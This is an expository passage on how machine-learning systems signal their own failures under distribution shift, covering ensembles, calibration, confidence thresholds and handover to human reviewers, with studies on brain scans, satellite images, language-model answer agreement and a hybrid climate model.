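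The two kinds of spread don't always occur together. Five separately trained networks might all give a 10% chance of 40 degrees tomorrow, so their forecasts match even though tomorrow's weather is uncertain. If they gave chances of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, their forecasts would differ, which could be a sign that the training data don't determine the odds.

WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast, another of the four learned systems in Van Velthoven and colleagues' comparison, generate varied forecasts within each network and also use several separately trained networks. GenCast-mini did worse than both on wind, but it also works on a coarser grid than the full GenCast and learned from older data than the other two systems, so the comparison can't show whether separate training made the difference. The studies by Zhang and colleagues don't suggest that averaging different learned models would help much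 with records. The models' record forecasts were positively correlated, which the team interprets as a tendency to make errors on the same events. The correlation doesn't establish this, since any two good forecasts will resemble each other because both follow the weather. Testing whether the errors coincide would require comparing which records each model missed.

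## Whether a system signals its own failures

When five networks give different odds of a hot day tomorrow, a forecaster can see that the odds are doubtful. This disagreement can limit the harm from a fall in accuracy if it appears in the cases where the predictions are unreliable and a person or another program can take over those cases.

### Brain scans from a new hospital

Malinin and colleagues tested this on MRI scans of people with multiple sclerosis, a disease that leaves lesions in the brain. The network must label each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel, here one cubic millimetre) as lesion or healthy tissue. The training set has only 33 scans, from Rennes, Bordeaux, Lyon and the Dutch town of Best. Another 33 scans from the same places form the familiar test set, and 74 from Lausanne form the shifted one. Scanners, image resolution and the guidelines for marking lesions vary between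 locations.

The score is a version of the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the network's markings and the experts':

Dice = 2 × (voxels that both mark) / (voxels the network marks + voxels the experts mark).

If each side marks 100 voxels and 60 of them are the same, the score is 60%. Patients with more lesion tissue tend to get higher scores, so the team used a version of the score that corrects for this.

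The study compared U-Net, a convolutional network, with UNETR, which uses a transformer to process the scan. For each type, it averaged the outputs of five separately trained networks. It also tested Monte Carlo dropout on U-Nets trained with dropout, averaging five runs of a single network. The table includes the area under the error-retention curve, which reflects both accuracy and uncertainty (smaller is better).

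| System | Score, familiar | Score, Lausanne | Drop (points) | Area, familiar | Area, Lausanne |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 67.6 | 55.8 | 11.8 | 2.77 | 9.87 |
| Five U-Nets | 68.9 | 57.5 | 11.4 | 1.76 | 7.40 |
| U-Net with dropout | 63.9 | 54.4 | 9.5 | 2.66 | 9.71 |
| Five runs with dropout | 61.8 | 50.1 | 11.7 | 2.52 | 7.89 |
| UNETR | 69.3 | 56.8 | 12.5 | 1.95 | 6.47 |
| Five UNETRs | 71.4 | 59.5 | 11.9 | 0.63 | 2.88 |

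Averaging five UNETRs makes degradation more graceful mainly in the sense that users can detect the loss of accuracy more easily. It barely reduces the loss itself, from 12.5 points to 11.9. On the Lausanne scans, averaging cuts the area by 55% but the error (100 minus the score) by only 6%, so most of the improvement must come from uncertainty estimates that identify errors better. The difference is even clearer in the five runs with dropout, which score 4 points lower than the single network but still have a smaller area.

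The uncertainty estimates also get worse under shift. For the five UNETRs, the area is more than four times as large in Lausanne as at the familiar hospitals.

Averaging may not explain all of the improvement. The team measured uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities for single networks, but by how much the members' predictions differ for ensembles, so the figures reflect a change of measure as well as a change of system. The team also didn't compare the ensembles with a larger single network, and Abe and colleagues found that disagreement between members added little to the uncertainty already present in their individual predictions. Architecture mattered too. A single UNETR had a smaller area than five U-Nets in Lausanne, but at the other held-out hospital, in Ljubljana, the five U-Nets had the smaller area (4.66 against 6.17).

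The area also depends on the assumption that someone corrects the doubtful voxels. Malinin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this, and that it is unclear how to show doctors the uncertainty of individual voxels without distracting them.

### From a score to a handover

A system that can hand over doubtful cases works roughly like this:

1. The model makes a prediction and gives it a confidence score.
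2. Ordinary software compares the score with a threshold.
3. If the score is high enough, the system uses the prediction.
4. Otherwise the system abstains, and the case goes to a fallback, such as a simpler model, a fixed rule or a person.

SE-ML's *Design Hierarchical Fallback Architectures for Resilient ML Inference*, part of a catalogue of engineering practices, recommends falling back first to a smaller or more specialised model, then to hand-written rules, and finally to a human reviewer or to giving no answer. A system can hand over when its confidence is low, when an input lies outside the training distribution, or when an output breaks a known constraint, such as a physical limit. SE-ML also advises engineers to log every handover, since a rising rate can indicate drift, and to test the fallback as thoroughly as the main model. It presents no experiments to show how well this advice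 works.

The right threshold depends on what errors and handovers cost. Suppose an error costs e, a handover costs h, and the reviewer is wrong with probability r. If the model's prediction is right with probability q, handing over is cheaper when

(1 − q)e > h + re, or equivalently q < 1 − r − h/e.

If an error carries a penalty of 100, a handover carries a penalty of 10 and the reviewer is wrong 2% of the time, the system should hand over cases where its confidence is below 88%. Raising the handover penalty to 40 lowers this threshold to 58%. The rule assumes that the confidence score is the probability of being right. With the 88% threshold, a model that is right only 70% of the time when its confidence is 95% will keep cases that it should hand over.

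### Fewer final errors from a less accurate system

Suppose two systems each process 1,000 cases, and a reviewer who is always right checks the 200 cases each system is least certain about. System A is 90% accurate, but its confidence poorly predicts its errors. System B is 88% accurate, and most of its errors are among its least certain predictions.

| System | Errors before review | Errors among the 200 reviewed cases | Errors left |
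|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 120 | 90 | 30 |

B makes more errors than A but leaves fewer than half as many uncorrected. With a penalty of 100 for each uncorrected error and 10 for each handover, the total is 9,000 for A and 5,000 for B. Without a reviewer, A would have the lower total, at 10,000 against 12,000.

Suppose B's engineers set a threshold that sends 200 familiar cases to the reviewer, and leave it fixed. A shift then raises the number of errors from 120 to 300. The result depends on what happens to B's confidence.

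| Situation | Errors before review | Cases handed over | Errors among them | Errors left | Error rate among accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | 120 | 200 | 90 | 30 | 4% |
| Shift, confidence falls too | 300 | 450 | 280 | 20 | 4% |
| Shift, confidence stays high | 300 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 25% |

If confidence falls along with accuracy, the threshold still keeps the error rate among accepted cases at about 4%, but the reviewer has more than twice as much work. A reviewer who has time for only 200 of the 450 cases, and takes them in order of arrival, will catch about 124 errors and leave 176. If confidence stays high while accuracy falls, a quarter of the accepted predictions are wrong, but the number of handovers doesn't change, so the problem doesn't show up in the log.

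### Confidence under shift in current models

A video question-answering test came close to the favourable case. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) gave 300 multiple-choice questions to Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model that can process images. The model received up to 18 frames from each video and reported its confidence with each answer. With a confidence threshold of 0.71, it answered 63.7% of the questions and got 9.4% of those wrong. When Ortiz cut the frames to six and kept the same threshold, it answered 53.7% and got 9.3% of those wrong.

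Ortiz still considers this a failure, because median confidence stayed at 0.9 with two thirds of the frames missing. But many questions don't need all the frames. Without a threshold, the error rate rose by only 3.8 points, and mean confidence fell by a similar amount, 2.8.

Other results in the study support his concern better. In a separate run, he measured confidence as the probability the model gave its chosen option. When all six frames came from the first half of the video, accuracy fell by 5 points, but mean confidence fell by only 1.

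Satellite images gave much worse results. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested geospatial foundation models, large networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images so that others can adapt them to tasks such as classifying land use. They trained a linear classifier on top of each of 16 image encoders, eight of them geospatial and most of the rest pretrained on ordinary photographs. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity.

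Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at the middle level of cloud and 15% at the highest. For the geospatial models, expected calibration error rose from 0.034 to 0.400 at the middle level, almost always because confidence was too high. A model's calibration on clean images was a poor guide to its calibration under cloud.

One of the team's three remedies, temperature scaling fitted on 400 clean images, left the geospatial models' calibration error at 0.403. To see why, suppose a two-class model is 95% confident on clean images but classifies 88% of them correctly. Dividing its score by 1.5 before converting it to a probability lowers its confidence to 88%, which matches its accuracy. If the model is also 95% confident on cloudy images but classifies 50% of them correctly, the same correction still gives 88%. Ovadia and colleagues had already found this weakness in older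 networks.

Ensembles helped somewhat at the middle level of cloud. For one encoder, averaging cut calibration error by 0.026 at that level but raised it by 0.027 at the highest. Each ensemble was five linear classifiers on one frozen encoder, so all its members received the same features. Separately trained networks, like those in the brain-scan study, might have done better. The third remedy, replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, roughly halved calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

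Lehmann and colleagues also tested abstention by leaving out the least confident 10% of predictions. On clean images, this raised accuracy on the rest, but the gain fell to about zero as cloud increased. Part of that decline is unavoidable, because at 15% accuracy, removing 10% of the predictions raises accuracy to only 16.7% even if all of them are wrong.

A better indicator is the team's measure of how far the confidence ranking is from perfect. A score of zero is ideal. The second row below is a rough calculation from the average accuracies.

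| Ranking of predictions | Clean | Middle level of cloud | Highest level of cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| By confidence | 0.038 | 0.187 | 0.201 |
| Random | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

The confidence ranking gets closer to random as cloud increases, but a reviewer with a fixed amount of time could still find more errors by starting with the least confident cases than by checking cases at random. A fixed confidence threshold would let most errors through.

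### Agreement between a language model's answers

Language models offer another source of confidence, because one can ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers match. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested this with nine models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Asking 100 times is expensive, so they also developed a cheaper method:

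1. Ask the model each of a set of unlabelled questions twice, and record whether the two answers agree.
2. Train a small predictor to estimate the chance of agreement from the model's internal state after its first answer.
3. Adjust the predictor's output on a separate set of questions, so that a score of 60% means that the answers agree about 60% of the time.
4. In use, generate one answer and take the adjusted score as its confidence.

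The team then used different languages or question sets for calibration and testing. The average calibration error was 0.175 for the model's own token probabilities, 0.110 for the method that uses less compute and 0.074 for agreement with 100 sampled answers. In one case, where the calibration and test questions came from different mathematics collections, adjusting token probabilities directly, without the learned predictor, raised the error from 0.101 to 0.140.

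This shift is narrower than the one caused by cloud in satellite images. The test questions differed from those used for calibration, but they were not necessarily unfamiliar to the language model. The 100-answer method samples new answers for every test question and needs no calibration data, so this shift can't affect it. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among answers will be misleading when a model consistently gives the same wrong answer. Fortuna and Bertalanič found such shared errors in repeated answers to Fermi problems.

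### A climate model that mixes two schemes

A fallback can also take over gradually. In *Beyond the Training Data*, Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025) built a hybrid climate model that calculates convection, the rising and sinking of air in storms, with both a neural network and the conventional Tiedtke scheme. The network learned from simulations by a different climate model, so running it inside the team's model, ICON, was itself a distribution shift.

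1. For each column of air, the network predicts the effects of convection and also the size of its own error.
2. The program converts the predicted error to a percentile q, using the errors predicted on held-out data from the original climate model.
3. Below a lower threshold p₀, it uses only the network. Above an upper threshold p₁, it uses only the Tiedtke scheme.
4. Between the thresholds, the network's share is λ = 1 − (q − p₀)/(p₁ − p₀), and the Tiedtke scheme supplies the rest.

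With thresholds at the 10th and 60th percentiles, for example, a predicted error at the 35th percentile gives each scheme half the weight. The weights change gradually to avoid a jump when a case crosses a threshold.

The table gives the error in average rain and snow at each latitude, in millimetres a day, compared with observations.

| Scheme | One-year run | Twenty-year run |
|---|---|---|
| Tiedtke only | 0.491 | 0.382 |
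| Network only | 0.600 | 0.459 |
| Mixed, thresholds 10 and 60 | 0.387 | 0.380 |

The mixture clearly beat both of its parts over one year, but the team had picked these thresholds from many candidates because they gave the lowest error against the same observations. Over twenty years, the mixture's advantage over the Tiedtke scheme almost disappeared. The mixture had the smallest average temperature bias, at −0.26 degrees against 0.5 for Tiedtke and 1.03 for the network alone, but Tiedtke was better on some other measures.

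The first versions broke down after one and a half to three years. Once the team added random noise to the training inputs, both the mixture and the network alone ran for twenty years, so mixing wasn't what kept the long runs stable, either. The team also trained the mixture's network, but not the standalone one, with a penalty for breaking conservation laws, so the difference between the two systems isn't due to mixing alone.

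In the one-year ICON run, the network's average share was 67%. It would have been 35% if predicted errors had been distributed as in the original climate model. The network therefore predicted smaller errors in the unfamiliar model than in the one it was trained on. Easy conditions may have been more common in ICON, but Heuer and colleagues suspect that the network underestimated its errors. They argue that in a warmer climate the conventional scheme would take over where the network predicts large errors. That works only if predicted errors rise in the new conditions, and they fell in the move to ICON.

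### When a shift misleads the confidence score

A network usually computes its confidence from the same features as its prediction, so a misleading cue can distort both. When Lehmann and colleagues corrupted images, the internal representations of geospatial encoders changed less than those of encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs. The geospatial encoders' confidence also responded less, and they made more than twice as many highly confident errors on strongly altered images. The smaller change in representations may explain some of this overconfidence, but the evidence is only a correlation, and one geospatial encoder, Panopticon, was the least overconfident of all even though its representations changed little.

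To detect likely failures, a system can measure how far an input is from the training data instead of relying on the model's confidence. Heuer and colleagues think a separate detector that does this might be more reliable than their predicted errors, though harder to implement. Lehmann and colleagues also recommend looking at internal representations. But if a representation hardly changes under cloud, the distance measured in it may hardly change either, so the detector could miss the same failures. A rule that rejects physically impossible outputs doesn't depend on the network's features, but it misses errors that look plausible.

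Afrin and Shihab's proof that unlabelled data can't guarantee calibration in a new domain applies to all these signals, so some predictions have to be checked against correct answers. In the invented example where confidence stays high, a reviewer could check 40 randomly chosen cases from the 800 that the system accepted. About one or two would be wrong on familiar data and about ten after the shift, a clear warning despite the normal confidence scores. By then, however, the system has already used some of the wrong predictions.
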